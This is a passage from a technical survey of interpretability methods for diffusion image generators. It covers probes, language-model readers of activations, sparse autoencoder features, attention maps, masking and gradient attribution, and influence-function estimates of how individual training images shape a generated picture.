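Ji and colleagues also used a linear probe during training. They added a term to the training objective that rewards activations from which the probe can locate the instructed object, and discarded the probe afterwards. OpenWAM's success rate on new instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. In one layer, the average length of I grew from 3.4 to 14.1 while its direction stayed nearly the same, so the training seems mainly to have strengthened an existing signal.

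### Language models that answer questions about activations

A probe can find only properties that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) replaced the probe with a language model that answers open-ended questions about a generation run in progress.

The experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which predicts velocity, in runs of 28 steps. The activations read from each layer consist of 1,024 vectors, one per image patch. A small convolutional network condenses these into 64 vectors of the size that the language model Llama 3.1 8B uses for words. These go into Llama's input before a question such as "What is the person repairing?" Training adjusts the convolutional network and small additions to Llama's weights, but leaves the image generator unchanged.

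The training data came from 500,000 generated images. For each one, another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote roughly five question-answer pairs. Some concern details stated in the prompt, and others concern details that appear only in the picture, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt is just "capital letter a". To discourage guessing, Yamamoto and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna each image-specific question on its own and discarded the question if the model confidently guessed the right answer. They trained separate readers for steps 6, 13 and 21.

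They tested the readers on 6,000 questions about 1,000 new runs. At step 6, the noise level is still about t = 0.91. The table shows the share of correct answers at that step, as judged by Gemini 3.8 Flash:

| Source of the answer | Details in the prompt | Details not in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reader without activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Reader with activations from another run | 22.2% | 37.5% |
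| Vision-language model shown the decoded x̂0 | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Reader with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The reader clearly gets information from the activations. One of the two judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, had written the training answers and might have favored similar wording. This is unlikely to explain the result, because Luna agreed with the other judge, Gemini, on more than 90% of the reader's answers. Yamamoto and colleagues did not compare either judge's ratings with human ratings.

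The comparison with x̂0 is less conclusive. The reader was trained on 2.5 million questions about this generator's activations, whereas the vision-language model had not been trained specifically on blurred, half-finished pictures. The activations may contain much that is missing from x̂0, or the vision-language model may have failed to interpret the blurred images. Comparing the reader with a model equally well trained on x̂0 would distinguish these explanations.

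Guessing from context is a more serious risk with a language model than with a linear probe. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined readers that describe the activations of other language models. A trained reader correctly answered 64% of questions such as which currency a country uses, and the same language model scored 64% when given only the original text. Li and colleagues also reconstructed the text from the activations, and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well for most types of question. A reader could therefore recover the input from the activations and answer from its own knowledge, without revealing what the studied model knows. When the reader knew facts that the studied model did not, it often supplied them.

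A reader of an image generator could do the same by recovering the prompt and guessing what such a picture usually contains. Yamamoto and colleagues partly tested this by giving the original Llama the prompt alone. It answered roughly 80–90% of the questions about the prompt, far more than the reader did, so there is little reason to read such details from activations. But on details not in the prompt, the reader did better than Llama at every step they tested. It also beat a vision-language model that received both the prompt and the decoded x̂0.

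That still doesn't account for the advantage the reader gained from training, which taught it what this generator tends to draw. A stricter control would train the same language model on the same questions but give it only the prompts. Researchers could also run the prompt "capital letter a" from many starting noises and swap the activations between those runs. The swap would make the reader less accurate if it reads the colour from the activations, but not if it infers the colour from the prompt.

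Some details became readable earlier than others. Between steps 6 and 21, accuracy rose only a little on questions about layout, lighting and viewpoint, but a lot on questions about texture, clothing and colour. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that layout appears early, and researchers have also predicted layout from the features of sparse autoencoders. But Yamamoto and colleagues point out that a low score at an early step may mean either that the information is absent or that the reader can't extract it. They also describe parallel work by Dahary and colleagues, who found a lot of information about the final image at early steps in the vectors at a diffusion transformer's text positions, presumably because text and image vectors exchange information in such models.

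To test whether the reader's answers depend on activations that affect the picture, Yamamoto and colleagues trained small additions to the image generator's weights until the reader gave a desired answer, such as "Pencil" to a question about the medium. The pictures changed as intended. If the reader had relied on by-products with no effect on the image, the training could have changed its answers without changing the pictures. Across eight styles and other attributes, with a tight limit on how much else could change, the method succeeded for 41% of images, compared with 16% when the vision-language model guided the training and 17% for an existing steering method. With a looser limit, the figures were 81%, 31% and 76%.

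These figures may be somewhat optimistic for all three methods, because Yamamoto and colleagues chose the steering strengths on the same 32 prompts per attribute that they used for the final scores. The training also changed weights in 21 of the generator's 24 blocks, so it links the reader's answers to the finished picture but doesn't identify which activations produced the pencil lines.

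## Sparse autoencoder features over the course of generation

A sparse autoencoder is trained on a layer's activations alone, without the labels a probe needs. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, so that adding a few of them together approximates any activation the layer produces. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to.

The method relies on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes far more properties than a layer has numbers. The network would do this by giving each property its own direction and using only a few at a time. If that is right, a single number in the layer responds to unrelated properties, and a good dictionary would separate them.

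### Learning and labelling a dictionary

Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, built such dictionaries for Stable Diffusion 1.4. At each grid position, they recorded what a block containing cross-attention adds to the data passing through it (its output minus its input). This is a vector a of 1,280 numbers. The encoder turns it into a code z of 5,120 numbers:

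z = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(a − b)))

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest numbers, here 10 or 20. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

â = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is one feature f_i, so â is b plus a sum of at most k features, each multiplied by its entry in the code. Training adjusts both matrices and b to reduce the squared error ‖a − â‖². A second loss term trains long-inactive features to reconstruct the remaining error, because many features would otherwise never activate.

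Suppose a toy dictionary has the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and its encoder uses the same three directions, with b = 0 and k = 1. The activation (3, 4) gets the scores 3, 4 and 5. TopK keeps only the 5, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), so one active feature represents an activation with two nonzero coordinates.

To label the features, Tinaz and colleagues generated images from 40,000 other prompts and had existing vision models name and outline the objects. They compared the area where a feature was active with each outline, using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. If the IoU exceeded 0.5, they gave the feature the object's name. One feature, for example, had the labels "lawn", "golf course" and "football field".

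Other researchers show a general-purpose model the images that most activate a feature and ask it what the images have in common. Tinaz and colleagues avoided this because such models miscount objects, get positions wrong and give answers that depend on how the request is worded.

### Predicting the layout at the first step

Tinaz and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of 50 steps, and for three blocks: the U-Net's 8 × 8 bottleneck and one block on either side of it. They then tried to predict where each object named in 5,000 new prompts would appear. At each position, they turned the labels of the most active features into word vectors, and predicted the object there if these vectors were close enough to the vector for its name.

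At the first step, the marked areas in the bottleneck overlapped the objects in the finished picture with an average IoU of about 0.26, which for two regions of equal size means sharing 41% of their area. The scores rose until the middle of the run and then levelled off, partly because the vision models' outlines were often worse than the predictions.

An IoU of 0.26 is hard to judge without a baseline. Sky is usually at the top and grass at the bottom, so a guess from the prompt alone would also score above zero. Scoring each prediction against the image from another run of the same prompt would provide a baseline and show how much the features reveal about their own run beyond what the prompt does.

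At the first step, x̂0 showed no recognisable trace of the layout. This is expected, because the best x̂0 at t = 1 is the same average for every starting noise. But the activations depend on the starting noise, so features can reveal a layout before it appears in x̂0.

### Moving objects and changing styles

To test whether the features affect the picture, Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine an object to one quarter of the image. Inside that quarter, they replaced each bottleneck activation a with

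a + β‖z‖ · Σ f_c

where the sum runs over the features labelled with the object, ‖z‖ is the length of the code at that position, and β is the strength of the edit. Outside the quarter, they subtracted the same features. They tested ten objects, such as a dog and a book, and used a segmentation model to find the centre of each object.

For style, they added a cartoon feature, a beach feature (sea and sand), or a painting feature at every position. They counted an edit as successful if it made the picture more similar to the feature's labels, as measured by a model that compares images with text. They also measured how much the picture changed overall, on a scale where 0 means no visible difference.

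| Stage of the run | Object in the intended quarter | Closer to the intended style | Overall change from style edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.65 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.39 |
| Late | 23% | 78% | 0.11 |

Chance is 25% for the layout edits and about 50% for the style edits, where any increase in similarity counts. Early style edits rearranged the picture without giving it the style, and late ones changed little except texture. In the middle of the run, layout edits mostly caused distortions. In one picture, the edit turned a teacup in the chosen quarter into a book and left the large book where it was.

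Almost any edit would produce part of this pattern. In Wang and Vastola's theory, early edits change the layout and late edits change only the details, regardless of the network's internal structure. But the theory does not predict that a dog will appear in the requested corner, so that result is evidence about these features in particular.

The strength of the layout edits also varied by stage. It was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late. The drop from 80% to 35% therefore does not show by itself that the layout could no longer change, although stronger edits in the middle might only have ruined the pictures.

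Tinaz and colleagues suggest that early edits had to be so strong because the U-Net's shortcut connections carry the original layout past the bottleneck to the later layers, and the edit has to override it.

They also blame guidance, because the denoiser call with the empty prompt remains unedited. This is less convincing, since at the usual guidance setting a change made only in the call with the prompt should come out about 7.5 times larger. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that adding a feature in both calls made the two effects work against each other, and got better results by adding it in one call and subtracting it in the other.

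### One step, larger models and real images

Surkov and colleagues mainly studied SDXL Turbo, a distilled model that can generate a picture in a single step. They trained autoencoders on four of its eleven transformer blocks and used an app to paint features into pictures or remove them. They propose that an early block sets the composition, a later one adds details, and the last of the four fills in colour, texture and style. This order resembles the one multi-step models follow over the course of generation.

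They also built a benchmark from 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny", and started both runs of each pair from the same noise. They copied the features most distinctive of the pig from its run into the bunny's, then measured how much closer this brought the picture to the pig prompt and how much else changed. Most of the useful features for colour, material, background and style came from the last block, as they had proposed. Few came from the supposed composition block, perhaps because the paired pictures needed few changes of composition. The evidence for that block's role is therefore mainly the hand-made examples.

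Without further training, the same dictionaries also reconstructed activations from the four-step version of SDXL Turbo and from ordinary SDXL. This suggests that distillation leaves much of the model's internal representation unchanged.

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on FLUX.1, a flow transformer with 12 billion parameters. At first, more than 99% of the features never activated, although the autoencoders still explained over 60% of the variance in the activations. A few directions in FLUX.1's activations vary far more than the rest, and the autoencoders had mostly learned to reconstruct those. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally cut the share of features that never activated to below 30%.

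Features from FLUX could steer pictures, but only when the prompt already called for something similar. A feature for anime style changed the result for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person".

In *Revelio*, Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram studied what diffusion models represent when processing existing photographs. They added noise to each photograph, ran the denoiser with an empty prompt, and averaged the activations over all positions before training the autoencoder, so their features describe whole pictures rather than places in them. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, features from the bottleneck grouped pets by pose and position, those from a later layer by breed, and those from a still later layer by textures such as grass.

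Kim and colleagues mainly score a feature by the spread of class numbers among the ten pictures that activate it most. On a collection of 37 pet breeds, the breed-sensitive layer scored 8.59, only slightly better than the 10 to 11 expected from pictures drawn at random. Classifiers trained on the same activations give clearer evidence of breed sensitivity, identifying the breed 88.6% of the time from that layer and 70.0% from the bottleneck. Like a probe, this shows that the information is present, but Kim and colleagues did not edit any generated pictures.

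They also found no features for pose or composition in the diffusion transformer layers they examined. Tinaz and colleagues expect similar concepts in any architecture, because all denoisers share a training objective. The comparison in *Revelio* gives some reason to doubt this, though the two models were also trained on different data.

### Following a feature from step to step

A separate dictionary for each step makes it hard to tell whether a feature persists, because feature 524 at one step has no connection with feature 524 at the next. Tinaz and colleagues matched features between steps by comparing the word vectors of their labels, so the quality of a match depends on how accurate the labels are.

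One solution is to use a single dictionary for all steps. *TIDE* (2025) does this for diffusion transformers and adjusts the autoencoder to the current time. In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) extend it to four blocks of SDXL at once, with 10,240 features for all 50 steps. They found that activity related to a concept shifts during a run from an early block towards the bottleneck and later blocks. For "train" and "horse", features prominent in the early block fade while others rise in a late one.

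Each block has its own small adapter in front of the shared encoder, and the training objective rewards similar average codes across blocks. If the same numbered feature appears in two blocks, the match may therefore come from this objective rather than from a direction that SDXL itself uses in both.

A shared dictionary still describes each step separately. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, wanted each feature to describe a whole run and to show when something new enters it. They recorded activations in the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points of a 50-step run. The simplest method, joining the six vectors and training one autoencoder on them, produces features that mostly describe what stays the same, because activations at neighbouring points are so similar.

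They therefore fitted a linear formula that predicts each activation from the previous one, and kept only what it misses:

r_i = a_i − (W_i a_{i−1} + c_i)

The autoencoder receives the first activation and the five remainders, (a_0, r_1, …, r_5). Suppose a property has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 at the six points, and the formula predicts no change. The autoencoder then receives 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The single 1 marks when the property appeared, and running the formula forwards from there recovers the feature's whole course.

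In the experiment, 64% of the features had at least three-fifths of their effect at a single transition between points, compared with 4% when the autoencoder was trained on the raw sequences. To check the timing, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt partway through a run, for example from a cat to a tiger, at one of four points. They then estimated the switch point from when the five features that changed most act. The estimate was right in 60% of 1,160 cases, compared with 25%, the rate expected by chance, for features learned from the raw sequences.

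When each step had its own dictionary, a classifier located the switch better from all the features (63%) than from the new features (45%), because the step can be identified from which features are active. But separate dictionaries can't show how a feature changes over the course of generation.

The new method explained less of the variance in the activations (47%, compared with 58% for the raw sequences) but more of what changes between points (31%, compared with 18%). A dictionary that reconstructs activations better overall can therefore be worse at capturing how they change. The method treats whatever a linear formula did not predict as new, so a property that the network carries forward in a more complicated way would look new at each point. Yeung and colleagues leave open what their features mean and cause.

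### What a successful edit shows

Changing the bottleneck along these directions, early in the run and at this strength, moves a dog to the top-left corner in 80% of attempts. This doesn't show that the unedited model places dogs by activating these features.

One reason is the strength of the edits. In Tinaz and colleagues' formula, setting β to 4,000 makes the coefficient of each edited feature 4,000 times the length of the entire code at that position. The network never produces such activations by itself, so later layers may respond to them in ways that play no part in ordinary runs, as with the amplified instruction signals in robot controllers.

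Edits may also work without a dictionary. Surkov and colleagues' benchmark included a simple method that copies the whole activation from the pig's run instead of selected features, and it was highly effective. Copying selected features allowed finer control in eight of the nine categories of edit, but the more features they copied, the closer the results came to those of the simple method. The success of such edits shows that the activations in this block matter, but it is weaker evidence that the dictionary divides them up as the model does.

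Experiments on language models make this problem more serious. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with either the features or the encoder fixed at random values, or with the features allowed to move only slightly from a random start. On a test of targeted edits, these baselines scored 0.73 and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will line up with a given property by chance, and a researcher can select those and steer with them.

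Removing a feature that is active in an ordinary run is a better test of whether the model uses it. Lei and Yao came close to this when they erased concepts by subtracting ten selected features per block, in proportion to how active each was. On 142 prompts that can lead to nude images, the number of pictures a detector flagged fell from 59 to 1. But they subtracted five times what each feature contributed, and ten times for other concepts, rather than just the contribution itself.

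After Lei and Yao erased a horse, a person could appear with much the same outline, and after they erased a green truck, the green spread into the background. So the selected features mattered for what the object was, while other parts of the activations preserved its shape or colour. Explaining how the model makes a horse would require circuit analysis to find which components produce these features and which use them.

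Successful steering also doesn't show that the dictionary is complete. Lei and Yao's dictionary leaves 40% of the variance unexplained, and Tinaz and colleagues' best dictionaries for the bottleneck, with the prompt, leave 37–43%. Both teams add features to the original activation or subtract them from it, so the unexplained part remains during the edit and may account for much of the resulting picture. A test of how much it matters would replace the activation with its reconstruction at every step, finish the run and compare the picture with one from an unmodified run.

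### Would another dictionary look just as good?

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations of 100 numbers each by adding up about 20 of 3,200 known features at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real networks, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and nearly all the features they recovered were common ones. The fourth, TopK, which most of the image studies use, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common.

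Labels can also look convincing for the wrong reasons. Shabalin and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a dictionary made of stored activations, and the two scored about the same on how easily a language model could describe them. The scores did not reflect a difference visible on inspection. The autoencoder's features mostly matched objects such as hats and faces, while the stored activations matched colours, textures and regions.

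Tinaz and colleagues use the same vision models to supply the labels and later to evaluate the predicted layouts, so any systematic mistakes affect both the labels and the evaluation. A feature can get a name only if these models recognise a suitable object. Some features respond to a corner or an edge of the picture whatever it contains, and they suspect that the autoencoder uses these features to reduce its error when it can't find enough meaningful ones.

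Repeating the training can also produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights of autoencoders for the language model Llama 3 8B. Autoencoders with dictionaries of 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. TopK autoencoders varied more than an older type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a list of the features the model really uses.

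Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 autoencoders on a layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and found that a feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time on average. The features that almost never reappeared mattered little. They activate less often than the stable features, so the comparison deleted four times as many of them, and this still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions.

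The unstable features also lay in much the same region of activation space in every run. Any two non-parallel directions can describe every point on a sheet of paper, so two runs may learn different pairs that describe the same sheet. In that case, only the region is a real property of the model, not the individual features.

It is not yet known whether a second autoencoder trained on the same image model would learn the same features. Yeung and colleagues trained only one autoencoder per variant. Lei and Yao repeated the selection of features with different starting noises for the images, but not the training. About seven of the ten features selected for a given object stayed the same, and Lei and Yao now average over several starting noises.

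The most direct challenge to interpreting these features is that they can be easy to label without reflecting anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights. Another language model could often describe the resulting features about as well as features from trained models. A random network still passes on some of the structure of its input, which can make its features easy to label.

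Heap and colleagues also found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular words, while those from trained networks became more general in deeper layers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compared the two sets of features directly in a small model and found only slight similarity. So the scores may fail to distinguish trained from random networks even though their features differ.

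There is also some evidence from vision models. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) looked for features in the image-recognition network DINOv2 that respond to all members of a natural group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to nothing else. They found 479 among the autoencoders' features and 6 among the same number of random directions. This baseline is weaker than the one used by Korznikov and colleagues, who let the rest of the autoencoder adapt to the random directions. The result also comes from a network that does not generate images.

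The closest control for denoisers is Chen and colleagues' earlier comparison, in which linear probes predicted the layout far better from a trained denoiser than from one with random weights. Researchers could run the same comparison with sparse autoencoders by training one on a random-weight denoiser, labelling its features in the usual way and using them to predict the layout. At the first step, this would show how much of the 0.26 overlap depends on what the denoiser has learned.

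## Attributing images to words, regions and training data

Attribution methods score how much each input contributed to a particular output. For a picture of a red bicycle, the inputs could be the words of the prompt, regions of the noisy state, or images in the training set. Every such score implies that the picture would have come out differently without that word, region or training image. Testing this directly can mean generating thousands of pictures or retraining the model, so most methods estimate the effect from quantities that take less computation.

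### Adding up attention

For words, the cheapest quantities are the cross-attention weights, because every word already has a weight at every image position. A method called DAAM (diffusion attentive attribution maps) adds them up. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *What the DAAM*, enlarged each word's weights to the size of the picture and summed them over all steps, all cross-attention layers and all heads (units within a layer that compute their own weights):

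D(x, y) = Σ_steps Σ_layers Σ_heads (weight of the word at x, y)

They turned the map into an outline by keeping every pixel whose sum was at least a set fraction of the map's highest value. A fraction of 0.4 worked best overall.

The test of DAAM's outlines used 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. Half of the prompts were ordinary captions, and half were captions with randomly swapped nouns. The outlines overlapped hand-drawn ones with an average IoU of 0.59 to 0.65, depending on the prompts and the kinds of object. Marking the whole picture scored about 0.2, and CLIPSeg, a model trained to outline whatever a phrase describes, scored 0.71 to 0.79.

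Many words have no outline, so Tang and colleagues also asked people to rate the maps from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent). They excluded words that any rater found too abstract, such as "the". For the six parts of speech that remained, average ratings ranged from 3.4 to 4.2, with numerals and adverbs at the low end. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that different maps could suit the same word, and say that the ratings show only that the maps are plausible. (Their conclusion goes further and says that the two tests prove the method correct.)

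DAAM adds up the attention maps from all steps, so its result doesn't show when attention moves. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (Xiao and Legrady, 2026) keeps the maps for each step separate, using 60 prompts with 16 starting noises each. It measures how spread out a map is by its entropy, which is 6.9 for attention spread evenly over 1,000 positions and 2.3 for 10 positions. Its interface links the curve of entropy over the steps to the maps and shows where two words, such as "apple" and "table", compete for the same area.

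Most of the eight people in a pilot study identified four phases in an example run. But the interface always divides a run into four phases, so the result shows that people could read the display, not that the model works in four stages. Xiao and Legrady warn that users may take the maps as proof of cause and effect.

Newer transformers often have no separate cross-attention layer. ConceptAttention, a 2025 method for such models, adds extra text entries that can take in information from the image but cannot pass any back. It compares their vectors with those of the image patches after each attention layer. This gives sharper maps than attention weights do, even for words not in the prompt. Because the extra entries can't affect the image, their maps show where something is but don't identify what caused it to appear there.

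### A map for a missing frog

In *Attend-and-Excite*, Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023) gave Stable Diffusion a prompt that named a cat and a frog, but the picture contained only the cat. The map for "cat" highlighted the right region, while the map for "frog" highlighted irrelevant ones. Chefer and colleagues concluded that such maps are not viable explanations.

DAAM's outlines have the same weakness. The cut-off is a fraction of the map's own maximum, so every word gets an outline, even a word with very little attention anywhere. The segmentation test could not reveal this, because Tang and colleagues drew outlines only for objects present in the picture.

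The frog map may still have shown the weights correctly. Perhaps the word "frog" made those regions greener or smoother without producing a frog. Researchers could test this by removing the word's contribution in the highlighted regions, keeping the same starting noise, and seeing what changes.

Chefer and colleagues instead tried to make the frog appear. At each of the first 25 of 50 steps, their method finds the highest attention value of each object word and nudges the noisy state to raise the lowest of these values. In a survey of 65 people, pictures made this way received 91% of the votes for prompts with two animals, compared with 2% for ordinary Stable Diffusion.

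The maps for the cat and the frog then matched the picture, and Chefer and colleagues call them faithful. But the match shows only that the maps look right. The experiment also doesn't isolate attention as the cause, because changing the state affects everything the denoiser computes from it.

Attention can also predict a failure without causing it. Tang and colleagues found that both objects appeared in 52% of pictures for similar pairs, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", and in 61% for dissimilar pairs. When the two words' attention maps overlapped strongly, both objects appeared at most 36% of the time, compared with more than 70% when the maps overlapped little. The overlap may cause one animal to crowd out the other, or it may result from the failure, since both words may attend to the giraffe if it is the only animal in the picture.

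*Diffusion Probe* uses networks to predict the quality of a finished picture from the image model's attention maps early in generation. For FLUX, the predictions' rank correlation with an automatic quality score rose from 0.52 at the first step to 0.76 at step 5 of 25. This correlation was measured across many prompts, so it may partly reflect which prompts are hard. Using the predictions to choose among ten starting noises for the same prompt raised FLUX's average quality score only slightly, from 1.02 to 1.06, and SDXL's more, from 0.71 to 0.82.

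### Why a large weight need not mean a large effect

Researchers had already argued about whether attention explains a language model's answers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) summarise the dispute in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*. In 2019, Jain and Wallace, and separately Serrano and Smith, found that inputs with large attention weights are not necessarily important to the model's answer. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention can be a faithful explanation in some cases.

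Attention weights can be a poor measure of how much each word contributes, because a cross-attention layer multiplies each weight by a value vector before passing it on. Suppose a position gives one word a weight of 0.7 and another 0.2, and their values are 0.1 and 3. The first word contributes 0.07 and the second 0.6, so the word with the smaller weight contributes more. Stable Diffusion gives a high weight to the marker that opens every prompt, and Chefer and colleagues discard that marker before drawing their maps.

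An experiment that Tang and colleagues ran for another purpose illustrates the difference. They generated an image from the prompt "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" while holding all the cross-attention weights fixed. The shed turned grey or wooden along with the shovel. The attention maps were identical, so they can't explain why the shed changed.

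The change must have entered through the value vectors. It need not have come from the adjective's own entry, because the prompt encoder mixes information between words before the denoiser receives them. Chefer and colleagues point out that the entry for "cat" in "a blue cat" already contains information from "blue". The entry for "shed" may likewise have contained information from "wooden", and a map for "wooden" would not show that influence.

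A weight also has no sign. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish a region that supports an answer from one that counts against it. Liu and colleagues tested this in models that classify text or answer questions about pictures. They took the input with the largest score, removed it, and checked whether the model's confidence moved in the direction the score implied. For a positive score, confidence should fall. The table shows how often the direction was wrong:

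| Score | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

The gradient here measures how the model's confidence would change if the attention weight rose slightly, so it is negative where more attention would lower confidence. Attention weights alone did well on several older tests despite these errors, because those tests check only whether an input matters, not whether it raises or lowers confidence.

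None of these models generates images. To run the same test on an image generator, researchers would need to replace the confidence with another number, such as a detector's score for a frog in the finished picture.

### Masking regions and following gradients

Gradients can also attribute a picture directly, by measuring how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Backpropagation computes these gradients, but each backward pass through the network covers only one output number. Tang and colleagues rejected this approach for word maps because it needs a pass for every pixel through every step. Even for Stable Diffusion's 16,384 latent numbers, a 50-step run with guidance, which calls the denoiser twice per step, would require about 1.6 million backward passes through the denoiser. The computer would also have to store or recompute the activations from all 100 calls.

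A gradient can also be zero for something that determines the picture. In the two-position example, every deterministic run that starts above zero ends at +1. Changing the starting noise slightly doesn't change the finished picture, so the gradient of the picture with respect to the noise is zero, even though the sign of the noise determines the outcome. Removing or changing words in the prompt avoids gradients, but when Tang and colleagues tried it, even minor changes produced very different pictures.

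Park, Ju and Lee (2024), in *Explaining Generative Diffusion Models via Visual Analysis for Interpretable Decision-Making Process*, reduced the cost by explaining one denoiser call at a time. Their masking method, DF-RISE, works as follows:

1. Set a random selection of positions in the noisy state to zero.
2. Run the denoiser on the masked state and on the original.
3. Measure how similar the two noise predictions are in structure.
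4. Repeat with many masks, and add them up, weighted by the similarity.

A position scores highly if the prediction stays similar when the mask keeps that position. For "an astronaut riding a horse on Mars", the early maps highlighted the heads, and later ones spread to the rest of the scene. Park and colleagues concluded that the model generates the most meaningful structure first, then the details.

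The early maps are hard to trust, though. At high noise, the correct noise prediction is nearly a copy of the input, so masking any region should change the output by about the same amount. The final rescaling then magnifies whatever small differences remain. The masked states also contain flat patches, unlike the states the denoiser was trained on.

DF-CAM uses gradients to measure how each channel of a layer affects the output. A channel is one of the numbers the layer computes at every position. DF-CAM averages each channel's gradient over positions, multiplies the channel's activations by that average, then adds the channels together and keeps only the positive values. In a classifier, the output would be the score for a class such as "horse". DF-CAM instead uses the sum of all the numbers the denoiser outputs, and it isn't clear how that sum relates to whether the image shows a horse.

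Park and colleagues checked both methods with a deletion test and an insertion test. Deletion removes pixels in order of their score, starting with the highest. If the scores are right, the picture should soon differ greatly from the original. Insertion adds pixels back in the same order, and the difference should shrink quickly. The table shows the average difference over each process:

| Method | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (lower is better) |
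|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| DF-RISE | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| DF-CAM | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The paper's caption gives the opposite directions, which would suit a measure of similarity rather than difference. Both new methods beat random order. LIME, an older method that scores whole segments of a picture, did worse than random order on both tests, so beating it is only weak evidence for the new methods.

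The test can show which pixels matter to the denoiser only if the denoiser runs again after each deletion. Park and colleagues describe removing pixels from the image and comparing the result with the original. If they didn't rerun the denoiser before comparing, the scores show only which pixels affect the comparison.

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another check, in which researchers replace a network's trained weights with random ones and redraw the map. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned. Some popular methods for image classifiers failed this check. A denoiser with random weights wouldn't generate a picture, but researchers could feed it the states from a run of the trained model and compare the two sets of maps.

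### Estimating the effect of a training image

The direct way to attribute a generated picture to a training image is to retrain the model without that image and measure what changes. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024) takes this as the definition of attribution. Doing this for every training image would take thousands of training runs. Influence functions estimate the change from a single trained model.

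Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, derive the estimate in two steps. The first predicts how the best weights would shift if training image i counted slightly less. The second predicts how this shift would affect some measurement of the generated picture. Apart from a constant, the result is

score_i = g · H⁻¹ · g_i

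Here g_i is the gradient of the training loss on image i, and g is the gradient of the measurement. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves.

If a model's only weight is the number it predicts for every input, training it on 1, 2 and 9 with squared error gives a weight of 4, their average. The gradient of the loss on the 9 is 2 × (4 − 9) = −10, the curvature is 2, and the 9 is one of three examples. The estimated effect of removing it is therefore −10 / (2 × 3), or about −1.7. Retraining on just 1 and 2 would give 1.5, a change of −2.5, so the estimate has the right direction but is too small.

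TRAK, a popular method that Park and colleagues (a different group) published in 2023, includes a correction that divides the estimate by one minus the example's own share of the curvature. That share is a third here, so −1.67 is divided by two-thirds, which gives exactly −2.5. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), TRAK's developers found that leaving the correction out made little difference in practice. With thousands of training images, each one's share is usually tiny.

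The Hessian is a bigger problem because, for a small image model with 35.7 million weights, it would have more than a quadrillion entries. TRAK treats the trained network as if its output depended linearly on its weights, and uses random projection to compress each gradient to a few thousand numbers. It then replaces the Hessian with a much smaller table computed from the compressed gradients.

### Which training images matter at which step

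In *The Journey, Not the Destination*, Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) applied TRAK to single generation steps. For a state x_t, they asked which training images make the model more likely to produce the images it could still reach from there. They computed x̂0, added noise back up to level t, and measured how well the denoiser predicted that noise, using a smaller error as a proxy for a higher likelihood. Each measurement needs only one denoiser call, so they didn't have to differentiate through the whole run.

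In one run, a model trained on CIFAR-10 generated a picture of a horse. The share of completions containing a horse rose steeply between steps 650 and 500, counting down from 1,000. From about step 575, the training images with the highest positive scores began to show horses. After step 500, the images with the most negative scores, which push the run away from its final picture, began to show horses too. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that by then nothing could turn the picture into another animal, so the negative images could only push towards a different kind of horse, such as one of another colour.

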